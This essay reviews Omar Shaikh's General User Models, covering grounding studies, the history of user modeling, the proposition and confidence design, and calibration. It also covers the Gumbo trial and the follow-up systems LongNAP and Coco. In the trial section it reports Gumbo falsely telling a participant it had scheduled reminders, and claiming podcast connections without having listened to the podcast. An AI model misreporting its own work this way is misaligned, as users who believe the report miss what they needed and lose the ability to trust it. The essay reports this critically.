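# Omar Shaikh's General User Models: Inferring a Person's Context from Computer Use

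## What a general user model is and what problem it addresses

A general user model (GUM) is a collection of plain-language statements about one person, which software writes and keeps revising from records of what that person does on a computer. Each statement has a score for how well the evidence supports it, and other programs can search the collection. For example, when a friend's wedding invitation appears in a message thread on the user's screen, the software infers that the user is probably going to the wedding, in Chicago, with a confidence of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also infers, with a confidence of only 0.4, that the user may need to buy or rent a suit, which nobody in the thread has mentioned. An assistant that uses the GUM combines these statements with others in the collection, such as one about the user's budget as a doctoral student, and looks for cheap suit rentals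 in Chicago.

Something similar happened to Omar Shaikh, a doctoral student at Stanford and the work's first author. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) report that their assistant, Gumbo, found Shaikh a place to rent a suit after a friend's invitation appeared on screen. The exact confidence scores in the example deserve little weight, because the paper gives 0.6 for the statement that Shaikh owns no suitable formal wear, while his lecture slides, *Human-AI Grounding*, give 1.0.

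Four of Shaikh's six co-authors, Shardul Sapkota, Joon Sung Park, Diyi Yang and Michael Bernstein, were also at Stanford. Eric Horvitz was at Microsoft Research, and Shan Rizvi worked independently in New York. Shaikh and his co-authors posted the paper in May 2025. The *Omar Shaikh* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the published version in the 2025 proceedings of UIST, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on user interface software. The code is open source.

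Shaikh and his colleagues argue that software has a very partial view of the people who use it. A music service has a user's listening history and a television has a viewing history, but neither helps much with anything else. Shaikh calls these "pinhole" models. He applies the term to chat assistants too, because although they can discuss almost any subject, they have only what the user typed to them in this conversation or earlier ones.

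### From asking to observing

The complaint grew out of Shaikh's earlier research on grounding. Linguists and psychologists call the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share "common ground", and they call the process of building it "grounding". People do this all the time, mostly without noticing, when they ask "did you mean the other one?" or say "I see".

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often language models work to establish shared understanding. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message, which they could then compare with the human's. They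 counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements, and found that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one than the human messages. In the emotional-support and persuasion conversations, the model never asked for clarification. They also compared versions of other models and found that preference training, which tunes a model towards the answers people rate highly, widened the gap.

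Those turns were simulated, but *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used logs of real chats. Shaikh analysed them during an internship at Microsoft, and Horvitz was among the co-authors. Users asked the assistant to clarify three times as often as the assistant asked them, and they asked about sixteen times as many follow-up questions. In 45% of their turns, the assistants instead gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. Misunderstandings also tended to compound. In one set of logs, users repaired or rephrased something in 12% of opening turns, but after one such turn, the chance that they would do so again in the next rose to 30%.

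The same team built a benchmark of 1,740 real prompts, some of which should get a straight answer and others a question in return. Seven models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right on 96% of the prompts that needed a straight answer but only 2% of those that needed a question. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, and Shaikh's slides mention products that always ask before starting.

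Asking more questions helps. When the researchers prompted a small Llama model to ask a question wherever a second model predicted trouble, its score rose to 54%. But the user still has to do the explaining. Shaikh and his coauthors object that both usual remedies, asking questions and remembering past chats, are limited to the dialogue, while most of what would answer the question (the open draft, yesterday's email from a colleague) is outside it. A GUM gathers that material before the user asks for anything.

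The statements in a GUM may not count as common ground. Common ground requires both parties to hold the same information and have some sign that the other does too. The statements are only the system's guesses until the user reviews them and corrects or deletes the wrong ones, which Gumbo allows. If the user never reviews them, the assistant's assumptions may still be good, but the explicit checking that Shaikh's earlier papers found missing is still absent.

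### Older attempts

The idea of a general user model is about forty years old. In 1986 Finin and Drager, in *GUMS 1*, described a "General User Modeling System", written in the logic programming language Prolog and meant to keep long-term models of individual users for any application that needed them. A later book chapter, *GUMS*, presents it as a General User Modeling Shell. The system started from stereotypes, which were sets of facts and rules about a class of people. Under the stereotype "programmer", a user certainly knows what a file is, and by default also knows what a file directory is. If the user has never heard of directories, the system drops that default but keeps the stereotype, whereas a user who has never heard of files shows that the stereotype was wrong, and the system has to find another. Every fact was therefore true, false, assumed true or assumed false, an early, coarser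 form of the GUM's confidence scores.

Two years later, Kass and Finin (1988) proposed *A General User Modelling Facility*, arguing that each earlier system had relied on a model tailored to that system alone. Shaikh et al. (2025) make nearly the same complaint but cite neither of these predecessors.

According to Kobsa's 2001 history, *Generic User Modeling Systems*, nobody ever used GUMS together with an application. Its academic successors of the early 1990s hardly spread beyond the laboratories that built them. Some had features that look familiar now. One toolkit stored a list of evidence for and against each item about the user, and a system called Doppelgänger took in data from hardware and software sensors and let users inspect and edit their own models. When user modeling became a business, in the online shops of the late 1990s, the commercial products mostly gave up on being general-purpose.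 They chose what to show a customer next directly from what the customer had clicked or bought, often without explicitly representing the person's interests. Kobsa notes that this made it hard to use the information for any other purpose. The pinhole models that Shaikh objects to look a lot like descendants of those products.

Shaikh and his coauthors trace their work to a different set of sources, beginning with visions of what computers might become. In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, Weiser (1991) imagined technology that disappears into everyday life. In his central scene, an alarm clock offers coffee because its owner is about to wake. He called this ubiquitous computing and distinguished it from portable computing because, he argued, even the most powerful notebook keeps a person's attention on a single box. Apple's 1987 concept film *Knowledge Navigator* showed an assistant that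 looked up supporting material for its user and held back an unwanted call.

In the 1990s, Horvitz's Lumière project at Microsoft Research used Bayesian models to infer what a person at a computer was trying to do from their background, actions and queries (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, *The Lumière Project*, reposted online in 2013). These models compute the probability of a hidden cause from observed effects. Prototypes became the basis of the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97, whose paperclip Shaikh jokes about in his lecture. The Lumière team had to solve problems such as getting a stream of events out of the software and inventing a language to translate those events into variables the Bayesian model could use.

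The GUM removes that translation work. In GUMS, a developer had to write the rules about programmers, and the context-aware systems that followed Weiser needed a separate processing pipeline for each new sensor. The GUM uses a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, so it can take a screenshot or an email without an agreed format. Shaikh tried this with data nobody had planned for, exporting weight-training logs and step counts from a phone as plain text files and feeding them in. Although no one had written a rule about exercise, the GUM produced the statement, at confidence 0.6, that Shaikh was putting a paper deadline ahead of routine exercise. Someone still had to export the files, and each source generally needs a small piece of software to pass its records along, so the claim to accept any input holds only for what a user can get into text or pictures.

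### Observations, propositions and confidence

The design rests on three terms.

An **observation** is a raw record that goes into the GUM, such as a transcribed screenshot, an email or a notification, together with its source and time. In the wedding example, it is the screen showing the friend's invitation. Shaikh and colleagues describe observations as factual records rather than inferences. This is accurate for an email but slightly overstated for a screenshot, which a vision-language model must first transcribe and can misread.

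A **proposition** is one statement in ordinary language that the GUM infers from observations, such as "User is invited to friend's wedding." Several observations can support one proposition, and each may also support others. Topics aren't limited to a preset list, so a GUM may hold a lasting fact (Shaikh is a doctoral student) as well as a temporary one (he is debugging a memory leak). The GUM stores each proposition with a short written rationale and a link to the observations behind it.

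**Confidence** is the language model's score for how well the evidence supports the proposition. The score is given from 1 to 10 and is then rescaled to between 0 and 1. The proposition that the user has an invitation gets 1.0 because the invitation is on the screen. The proposition that the user needs a suit gets 0.4.

A profile with fixed fields can record that a user owns a suit only if someone thought to include that field beforehand. It must also either state something as fact or leave it out, but useful inferences are often uncertain. A confidence of 0.4, for example, is enough to justify a web search for suit rentals, because a wrong guess would barely inconvenience the user, but it isn't enough to justify ordering a suit.

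The GUM also has a theoretical motive. It borrows loosely from some accounts of conversation that treat common ground as a matter of probability, in which each speaker holds a range of possibilities about what the other has in mind and narrows it as they talk. In the GUM, a language model scores each proposition separately, and no rule of probability constrains how the scores relate. Two contradictory propositions could both have a score of 0.8 until the revising step compares them and the language model detects the conflict.

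### What other programs can do with it

Gumbo is the most ambitious program built on a GUM, but any application that has the user's permission can query one. Shaikh and his coauthors illustrate this with cases from his own computer use. They picked the cases and wrote the prompts, and they don't report how often the same approach failed, so these are demonstrations rather than controlled tests.

The simplest use of a GUM is to add context to a prompt. While writing the paper, Shaikh typed "help me with this section" to a language model. Without the GUM, the model returned a question about which section was meant. With it, the prompt also included the propositions that Shaikh was working on the Applications section (0.8), had recently read Weiser on calm computing (0.6) and had an advisor who had mentioned interface agents (0.5), along with the underlying observations. The reply offered an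 angle for that section and a draft paragraph. Shaikh's earlier benchmark had rewarded clarifying questions like the one the model returned without the GUM, but the GUM paper presents that question as a failure. I think the two positions are compatible only if a clarifying question is useful when the answer is unavailable but tiresome when it is already on the screen.

The other case is about notifications. Shaikh had missed the early registration deadline for CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, because the reminder arrived among many other notifications, such as an ice cream recipe, a billing notice and a job opening at a startup. The authors gave a batch like this to Llama 3.3, an open language model, and asked it to pick out the important ones. It selected all of them. They then added propositions from the GUM that Shaikh was happy as a doctoral student, had a major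 deadline coming, regularly ignored billing notices and made ice cream at weekends as a hobby. With these added, the model selected only the conference notice.

This is a nice result, but the comparison is weak because the first run had no information about Shaikh and could hardly have done better than guess. Three sentences Shaikh had typed about himself might have worked just as well as the GUM's propositions, but the paper does not test this. With the GUM, Shaikh did not have to type those sentences or remember to change them once the deadline had passed.

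In another example, which comes closer to a test, the authors asked Llama 3.3 whether this was a good time for a movie. The answer was yes, with a list of films unrelated to Shaikh's interests. When they added the GUM's propositions to the prompt, the answer instead pointed to the unresolved comments on the draft and the few hours left before the deadline. They then removed everything about the deadline from the GUM and asked again. This time the answer was yes, with films that fitted Shaikh's tastes. So the deadline propositions changed the model's answer, at least in this one case.

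## How the system builds its statements, and how accurate they are

While Omar Shaikh was writing the GUM paper, he kept switching between Overleaf, an online editor for research papers, and YouTube videos of ice cream recipes. Shaikh and colleagues use this habit as their running example of how the software gets from a screenshot to a proposition such as "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing." The software uses two open models. Qwen 2.5 VL 72B turns the screenshots into text, and Llama 3.3 70B, which accepts only text, writes and revises the propositions.

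### From screenshots to a scored statement

The Screen Observer takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. Qwen then transcribes on-screen details such as the running application, the open tabs and the open file, and describes what the user did over up to ten distinct frames. In a sample from Shaikh's own computer, Qwen described him designing a mock-up in one program, editing the paper in another and debugging Gumbo's interface in a third. The description also includes a guess that a warning in Overleaf was "possibly due to a formatting issue". Llama never receives the image, so it has no direct way to catch a wrong guess or a misreading.

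If the Audit module, a privacy filter, lets the text through, Llama writes four things in order. It starts with a rationale, such as that the user appears distracted, moving between a recipe video and intermittent typing. It then writes the proposition, using both the rationale and the observation. Asking for a rationale first generally improves a language model's answers, and the rationale gives the user some explanation of where the proposition came from.

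Next, Llama gives the proposition a confidence score from 1 to 10. The researchers found, as Katherine Tian and colleagues had before them, that asking the model for a number worked better than using the probabilities it assigns internally to its own words, which tend to be overconfident. Last, Llama gives a decay score, also from 1 to 10, for how long the proposition is likely to stay true. "User is eating ice cream" will be false within the hour, while "User is Ph.D. student" should hold for years. The scores printed in the paper are best taken as illustrations, since the same ice cream proposition has a confidence of 10 in the appendix and 6 in the main text.

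### Finding what the GUM already holds

A new proposition may repeat, extend or contradict an older one, so the GUM has to search for related propositions. Each observation produces several propositions, which require hundreds of searches, and using a language model for all of them would be slow. The GUM therefore makes a shortlist with a faster method and passes only the shortlist to a language model.

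The method that takes little compute is BM25, which scores a text by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more than common ones, repeated words count for more up to a point, and the score is adjusted for the text's length. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, trace BM25 to research from the 1970s and 1980s and call it one of the most successful text-retrieval algorithms. But it matches words rather than meanings. Shaikh and his co-authors give "User might have a sweet tooth" as an example of a proposition related to "User is periodically distracted by ice cream recipes", but the two share only the word "User", which is in nearly every proposition. If the search compares only the wording of the propositions, this pair might never reach the language model. The researchers say a search based on neural embeddings, which compares meanings,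 could easily replace BM25.

The GUM then adjusts each BM25 score for age, multiplying it by

exp(−α × k × age)

where α is the proposition's decay score, k is 2 and age is in days. The larger α is, the faster the proposition fades.

It also tries to avoid a shortlist of near-duplicates. It builds the list one proposition at a time, and at each step picks the candidate with the highest value of

λ × (adjusted relevance) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest proposition already picked)

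with λ set to 0.5, so that relevance and novelty have equal weight. Similarity here also depends on shared words. This method is known as maximal marginal relevance.

Suppose the new proposition is "User messaged ice cream recipes to colleague during a meeting", and the GUM holds three candidates. The relevance and similarity figures below are invented, and decay ranges from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Relevance | Decay (α) | Age in days | Age weight | Adjusted relevance |
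|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Views ice cream recipes while writing | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| B. Watches ice cream recipe videos | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| C. Makes ice cream at weekends | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

B goes first because it has the highest adjusted relevance and there is nothing yet for it to duplicate. If A's similarity to B is 0.7 and C's is 0.3, A gets 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.15, and C gets 0.5 × 0.34 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.02. C takes second place, although A is more relevant, because A mostly repeats B. The example assumes relevance scores between 0 and 1. Raw BM25 scores have no upper limit and could easily outweigh the similarity term, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling them.

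### Which way the decay score runs

The paper's example values for the decay factor α produce the opposite of what it describes. It gives "Author is a Ph.D. student" a factor of 1.0 and says that it decays slowly, while "Author is debugging a memory leak" gets 0.6 because it is transient. But under the paper's formula, the Ph.D. statement decays faster, keeping 14% of its relevance after one day while the memory leak statement keeps 30%. After a week both are close to zero, with the Ph.D. statement far lower.

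Other parts of the paper are also inconsistent about the direction of the scale. In the worked example of revision, a regular habit gets a decay score of 1, which fits the formula. But when Gumbo scores its suggestions for decay, 10 means that a suggestion stays useful for a long time, which fits the prose. The documentation of the released code doesn't resolve this inconsistency. General User Models' *Models API Reference* lists decay as a whole number and describes it only as a "Decay factor for this proposition". General User Models' *Core API Reference* shows queries going to a BM25 search function, which returns three propositions by default, but it gives neither the formula nor the direction of the scale.

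This may be only a slip in the paper's wording. If the software has the same error, the GUM drops the most durable facts about a person from its search results first. Even with the scale corrected, the formula heavily favours recent material. A proposition with the slowest possible decay, 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, loses three quarters of its weight in a week and more than 99% in a month unless something refreshes its date. If the software uses the whole-number scores without dividing them by ten, even that proposition loses 86% of its weight in a day.

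### Revising old statements

A language model then compares each shortlisted proposition with the new one and labels it practically identical, similar or unrelated. The GUM skips the new proposition if it duplicates a stored one, adds it if it is unrelated to anything stored, and revises if the two are similar.

To revise a proposition, Llama receives the old and new propositions with their rationales, scores and underlying observations, and writes a replacement. In the paper's example, the old proposition is that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing (confidence 6, decay 4). The new one is that the user messaged recipes to a colleague during a meeting (confidence 6, decay 2). The replacement is "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" (confidence 10, decay 1).

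The revised statement claims more than either original, since it adds both regularity and distraction, yet Llama raised its confidence from a middling score to the maximum. A second sighting is a good reason to raise confidence, but no rule limits how far a score can move. Revision can also lower confidence, most often when propositions contradict each other. A proposition whose confidence falls to zero stays in the GUM so the user can still find it, but ordinary queries leave it out.

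The documentation for a later, modified build of the software, also titled *Core API Reference*, includes the code for this sequence. The code saves each revision as a new version. It also links the incoming observation to every candidate proposition before sorting them, so a link in that build does not necessarily mean that the observation supports the proposition.

### The email study

Shaikh and colleagues recruited 18 people, mostly from an academic institution and with a median age of 26, to test whether the propositions were true. Each participant exported the last 200 emails from their primary Gmail inbox, with attachments and links, and fed them to a GUM in chronological order. Each then judged 30 propositions as true or false, ten from each of three versions of the system, and ranked the three versions' output.

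The full version could search all its earlier propositions and revise them. A second version could also revise, but had access only to a sliding window of past propositions. A third wrote propositions from the current email alone, without confidence scores. The comparison was necessary because a system can score well on accuracy with uninformative propositions. For example, one that wrote only that the user owns a computer would score 100%.

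| Version | Accuracy | Brier score | Win rate in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.15% | 0.17 | 0.618 |
| No retrieval | 73.28% | 0.36 | 0.463 |
| No retrieval or revision | 74.41% | none (no confidence scores) | 0.420 |

No version of the GUM was significantly more accurate than another. The three accuracy figures are within three percentage points of each other, with margins of error of four to eight points. Llama was right about three quarters of the time whether or not it could look anything up. These results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the study shows all the GUM's components to be "critical for accuracy".

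Participants preferred the propositions of the full system, which uses both retrieval and revision, to those of either reduced version, and the difference was statistically significant. The full system's Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was less than half that of the version without retrieval. Revision alone did not clearly improve on having neither. The researchers suspect that related emails often arrive far apart, so a sliding window rarely contains the proposition that needs changing.

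Participants judged every proposition with a confidence of 10 to be true, but the paper doesn't say how many there were. If there were 18, a tenth of the full system's 180, the true accuracy could still be about 85%. Participants also gave accuracy an average rating of 6.47 out of 7, but the survey question asked only about propositions with high confidence. The question also suggests that participants could see the confidence scores, and one remarked that a false proposition, drawn from a phishing email, had a fairly high score. Seeing a score of 10 may have made some participants more likely to agree with a proposition.

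Some of the true propositions are specific, such as one participant's annoyance at notifications from Academia.edu. Others would fit almost anyone, such as the inference that one participant was aware that investing can lose money. Another participant said, as a compliment, that people should use the system "instead of asking for zodiac signs", but people also rate their own horoscopes highly. The study did not include some propositions from a stranger's inbox as a control, which would have shown how much of the 76% was knowledge of the individual.

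When the GUM was wrong, it had often given too much weight to one part of a person's life, such as their finances, a hobby or a recent purchase. One participant said the emails in that account were "not representative of my life".

### Testing the calibration claim

Shaikh and colleagues describe the full system as well calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores match how often its statements are true. Its Brier score is 0.17, where 0 is perfect and answering 0.5 every time earns 0.25. But the score also depends on what share of the statements are true, and the paper gives no baseline that accounts for this.

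The simplest baseline gives every proposition the same confidence. If that confidence equals p, the share of propositions that are true, the Brier score is p × (1 − p). For the email study this is 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. (This and the other baseline figures below are calculated here from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.) The GUM's 0.17 is barely better, and the difference is well inside its margin of error of 0.03. Setting the confidence to p requires knowing the overall accuracy beforehand, which gives the baseline an unfair advantage, but a constant of 0.75 would have scored just as well.

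The comparison does not show that the confidence scores are worthless. A constant answer can't separate good guesses from bad ones, whereas the GUM's top scores picked out statements that were all true. The Brier score combines both qualities:

Brier score = p × (1 − p) + miscalibration − discrimination

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the share of statements at that confidence that were true. Discrimination measures how much that share varies across confidence levels. In the email study, the GUM's confidence scores helped distinguish true statements from false ones, but their miscalibration offset nearly all of that benefit.

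In the later screen study, in which five people ran Gumbo for five days, accuracy was slightly higher, at 0.79, but the Brier score worsened to 0.28. A constant answer of 0.79 would have scored about 0.17, which beats the GUM's score by much more than its margin of error of 0.04. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, which is also better, but within the margin. Since discrimination can't be negative, miscalibration must have been at least 0.28 − 0.17 = 0.11, which corresponds to a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of about a third of the whole confidence scale. The paper says that propositions remained "accurate and calibrated" in this study, but these figures support only the claim about accuracy.

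In the email study, the researchers stratified the sample, drawing propositions from across the range of confidence and time instead of at random, so neither the 76% nor the 0.17 describes a typical proposition in someone's GUM. A collection with a different mix of scores could do better or worse against the constant answer.

The researchers report that nearly all of the calibration errors were underconfidence, meaning that statements were true more often than their scores implied. They prefer this because an overconfident user model might treat a wrong guess about what someone wants as certain, while an underconfident one adapts more cautiously and is less likely to lose the user's trust. That preference is sensible for software that may act on its guesses, and the Brier scores are less worrying than they would be if the errors were mostly overconfidence, but the system is still miscalibrated.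 The paper also reports a handful of high-confidence propositions that were false, and says that the GUM sometimes invented applications that were not on the user's computer or connected unrelated propositions.

Much of the underconfidence probably comes from the prompt. The researchers ask Llama for a "support score" that captures how much evidence there is for a proposition, not how likely it is to be true. They tell the model to be conservative and to reserve scores of 8 to 10 for explicit, direct evidence that the user is actively engaging with the content. They also warn that the user may have glanced at an application on the screen for only a second. They then treat the rescaled score as a probability.

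The strength of the evidence for a statement often differs from the probability that it is true. If a company's internal staff page appears on the screen for a moment, the evidence that the user works there is thin, and a model following the prompt might reasonably give that statement a 3. Yet most people who open such a page are employees. The Brier score treats the 3 as a 30% forecast and penalises it when the statement proves true. Screenshots often capture such brief glimpses, which may be why the screen study had worse results than the email study, although the paper does not test this explanation.

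If this is right, much of the problem should be fixable. The researchers suggest better prompting or fine-tuning. It would be simpler to have users label a few hundred propositions, then convert each support score into the share of labeled propositions with that score that proved true. Newer models might also do better. The released package already differs from the system in the studies, since its default model is the smaller Qwen 2.5 VL 32B, according to the project's website, General User Models. For now, an application can reasonably use the scores to decide which propositions to trust first, but it shouldn't treat a confidence of 0.4 as a 40% chance that a proposition is true.

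## How Gumbo decides when to help, and how well it worked

Gumbo goes through the same steps each time the GUM adds a proposition. When the proposition about the friend's wedding arrives, Gumbo searches the GUM for related ones, such as those about the user's clothes and budget. It then prompts Llama 3.3 with all these propositions and their underlying observations, and Llama returns five concrete suggestions, including the search for cheap suit rentals. Gumbo drops any whose wording largely repeats an earlier suggestion, then decides which of the rest to show.

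### The rule for interrupting

The decision uses mixed-initiative interaction, an approach that Horvitz set out in 1999. Software should step in only when the expected benefit outweighs the expected cost of interrupting. Shaikh and colleagues put this into practice with four quantities for each suggestion:

- P is the probability that the user would find some value in it.
- B is the benefit of the help if the user does want it.
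- C_FP is the cost of a false positive, which here means a needless interruption.
- C_FN is the cost of a false negative, which means staying silent when the user would have wanted help.

If Gumbo shows the suggestion, the user gains B with probability P and otherwise loses C_FP. If it stays silent, the user loses C_FN with probability P and otherwise loses nothing. Gumbo therefore interrupts when

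P × B − (1 − P) × C_FP > −P × C_FN

Collecting the terms in P gives P × (B + C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, and so

P > C_FP / (B + C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose the suit search has a benefit of 8, a penalty for interrupting of 4 and a penalty for staying silent of 3, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The threshold for P is then 4/15, or about 0.27. If P is 0.4, interrupting is worth 0.8 and silence is worth −1.2, so Gumbo shows the suggestion. If P is 0.2, interrupting is worth −1.6 and silence is worth −0.6, so Gumbo stays silent.

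This threshold is low enough that the rule allows suggestions that would be unwelcome nearly three times out of four. Raising the interruption cost, C_FP, to its maximum of 10 while keeping the other two scores unchanged lifts the threshold only to 0.48. The threshold can exceed 0.5 only when the cost of a needless interruption is greater than the benefit of help and the cost of silence combined.

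The definitions probably make the rule even more permissive. P is the chance that the user finds *any* value in the suggestion, but the formula uses the suggestion's full benefit. B and C_FN may also overlap. If Gumbo could save someone from missing a deadline, Llama might count the deadline as both a benefit of helping and a harm of not helping. Without C_FN, the threshold in the example would be 0.33.

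Llama supplies every number in the rule. Shaikh and colleagues present this as an advantage, because earlier mixed-initiative systems needed a separate model of benefits and drawbacks, whereas Gumbo needs only a prompt. The prompt tells Llama to consider factors such as urgency and the user's focus. But the researchers don't report checking the resulting scores against what users wanted. They measured the calibration of the GUM's propositions, which doesn't show whether P is well calibrated. The subtraction also makes sense only if a point of disruption is as bad as a point of benefit is good, and the published prompt doesn't ask Llama to put the scores on a common scale.

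In practice, Gumbo showed too many suggestions. Each observation can produce several propositions, and each proposition produces five suggestions. Gumbo also applies the rule to each suggestion as if it were the only one, although a tenth interruption in an hour is surely more annoying than the first. The researchers therefore limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute, which stops the worst bursts but still allows sixty an hour.

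### Carrying out a suggestion

Gumbo tries to carry out a suggestion before showing it, unless doing so would have irreversible side effects, as ordering a suit would. It uses another prompt to have Llama identify the tools needed. Gumbo sends web searches and code to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and looks for files with the Mac's Spotlight search. The external tools are off until the user enables them. Gumbo can also operate the computer through OpenAI's Operator, but the researchers disabled this for the trial, partly because they found it too slow and buggy. Without Operator, Gumbo could still search, read and write, but it could do little that a user would need to undo.

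The user sees the suggestion with whatever Gumbo has produced so far, and can continue the work in a chat. They can also give a thumbs up or down, or write a comment. Gumbo turns this feedback into a sentence, such as "User disliked the following suggestion", and feeds it to the GUM as another observation. The feedback does not directly change P or the costs. A thumbs down changes a later decision only if the GUM infers a useful proposition from it and the search retrieves that proposition for that decision.

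### The five-person trial

Shaikh and colleagues tried Gumbo with five people, the most their university's ethics board allowed. The researchers knew each participant directly or through a mutual acquaintance. Gumbo watched each participant's screen silently for a day, then offered suggestions for four days. Afterward, the participants rated suggestions and gave interviews. The trial had no comparison condition, such as a version of Gumbo without the GUM or an ordinary chatbot with access to the same screenshots, so it can't show how much the GUM or the interruption rule contributed.

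Participants rated 25% of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. They labeled 20.69% as on track but failed in execution. The researchers don't report how many suggestions these percentages cover, but the number may be small, since 6 out of 29 and 12 out of 58 both round to 20.69%. Two of the five participants asked to keep the system after the study, with some changes to which propositions it displayed. That is encouraging, though people may be kinder to a system built by someone they know.

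The best suggestions drew on details that participants would otherwise have had to type out. For one participant who was about to move across the country with a roommate, Gumbo worked backwards from the move-in date to produce a schedule within their budget and found moving services, although half of the conversation with the roommate was not in English. For another, who was looking at a new research framework, it wrote a LaTeX outline relating the framework to their work, which is how that person usually starts on a new idea. The GUM contained the correct proposition that a third participant enjoyed planning travel. Gumbo offered this person a few ideas for their honeymoon but did not plan the itinerary.

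Gumbo's failures were often in execution. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders so that he could discreetly watch a college basketball game during work, but it had no access to notifications and had scheduled nothing. This is worse than an unwanted suggestion, because someone who believes the message may miss the game. The interruption rule has no term for this harm, because its B term rests on the assumption that the help works. In another case, Gumbo claimed to connect a podcast to a participant's research without having listened to it. The participant called the connections "total garbage", but the suggestion finally got them to listen to the podcast, and they then worked on the material for hours.

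Timing was the other recurring problem. Gumbo sometimes proposed a task while the participant was finishing it or after they had finished, and at other times it intervened too early. The scoring prompt mentions the user's current actions, but evidently that wasn't enough to prevent these mistakes.

Gumbo ran on models from early 2025, and models have since become much better at carrying out tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of short desktop tasks of the kind for which Shaikh and colleagues had found computer use too unreliable. Longer, messier work is still harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. A current agent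 would probably have set the reminders, but better execution doesn't fix suggestions that are late or unwanted.

### LongNAP: learning from what users did next

Gumbo guesses what a user needs with a general-purpose model whose guesses about that user have never been corrected. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, March 2026) describes a model trained on such corrections. LongNAP (Long-context Next Action Predictor) predicts what a person will do next on a device. To get the training signal, one only has to wait and see what the person does.

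The data came from an existing archive of phone screenshots. The researchers chose 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day over four weeks in March and April 2021, which gave them about 1,800 hours of screen time. A vision-language model turned the 1.9 million screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering an average of about 15 seconds. LongNAP uses the last 16 actions to predict the next eight, or roughly the next two minutes.

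It first writes a short guess about what the user is doing and uses it to search a memory of earlier observations and its own earlier reasoning. Then it revises the guess using what it found and predicts the eight actions. During training it makes several attempts, and Gemini 3.0 Flash scores each from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the user did. Reinforcement learning makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely, and the reasoning behind the best prediction goes into the memory.

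The researchers trained a separate model for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth week. LongNAP's average similarity score was 0.38. The best baseline, Gemini 3.0 Flash prompted with retrieved examples of the user's past behavior, scored 0.27. LongNAP's small open base model scored 0.21 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same people's actions. On a subset of five users, LongNAP's score fell to 0.32 without the memory search, so the search helped as well as the training.

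An average of 0.38 is hard to interpret, so the researchers also counted predictions that scored at least 0.5, a score that roughly means the main actions are right but some details or their order are wrong. By this standard, 17.1% of predictions were well aligned with what the user did. The figure rose to 25.9% in the 10% of cases where LongNAP was most confident. They measured confidence by how closely 20 sampled predictions agreed, whereas Gumbo asks a model to state a number. An assistant could use this measure to stay silent when the predictions disagree, although even the most confident predictions usually scored below 0.5.

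The same AI judge provided both the training reward and the test score, so LongNAP may have learned partly to make predictions that this judge scores highly. As a check, two of the authors compared 300 pairs of predictions by hand, and LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons. The whole gain is therefore unlikely to be an artifact, though a comparison by outsiders would be more convincing.

The researchers did not compare LongNAP with a GUM, so the results don't show which gives the better picture of a user. They also have different uses. LongNAP's forecast of the next two minutes could help an assistant avoid suggesting something the user is already about to do, but it wouldn't reveal that the user needs a suit next month. People also don't always want help with what they are about to do, especially when it is procrastinating. The researchers released a demonstration assistant, SleepWalk, that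 passes LongNAP's predictions to a computer-use agent, but they did not report testing whether people found it helpful.

### Coco: learning from reactions

Coco, a desktop assistant from November 2026, learns directly whether its help was welcome. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) splits it into an Observer Agent, which watches the screen and decides whether to offer help, and an Execution Agent, which does the work. The Observer writes down what the user is doing and their likely goal, gives a reason for or against helping, and then answers yes or no, without calculating an expected utility from separate scores. It takes about three seconds on average on the graphics card used in the study, which should reduce late suggestions.

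The GUM is part of Coco's memory. Coco periodically turns the Observer's notes into propositions, using prompts adapted from Shaikh's, and links each proposition to the notes that support it. (Coco's prompt states that a decay score of 10 means lasting information, a point the GUM paper left unclear.) Before each decision, the Observer receives its most recent notes and the propositions most relevant to them.

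Coco then learns from how the user reacts. The decision to offer a suggestion counts as right if the user engages with it and wrong if the user rejects it. Learning from these reactions alone could teach Coco to say nothing, since users can't reject a suggestion it never makes. So the same model also looks back for chances it missed, such as times when the user got stuck, repeated an operation or turned to an AI tool. It rewrites its mistaken decisions and uses the corrected versions to fine-tune itself or to revise a list of plain-language rules in its prompt.

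The user study used the list of rules. Ten people had Coco on their computers for a week, and Shao and colleagues tracked a score called F1. It combines precision, the share of offers that the user wanted, with recall, the share of the user's needs that Coco met:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

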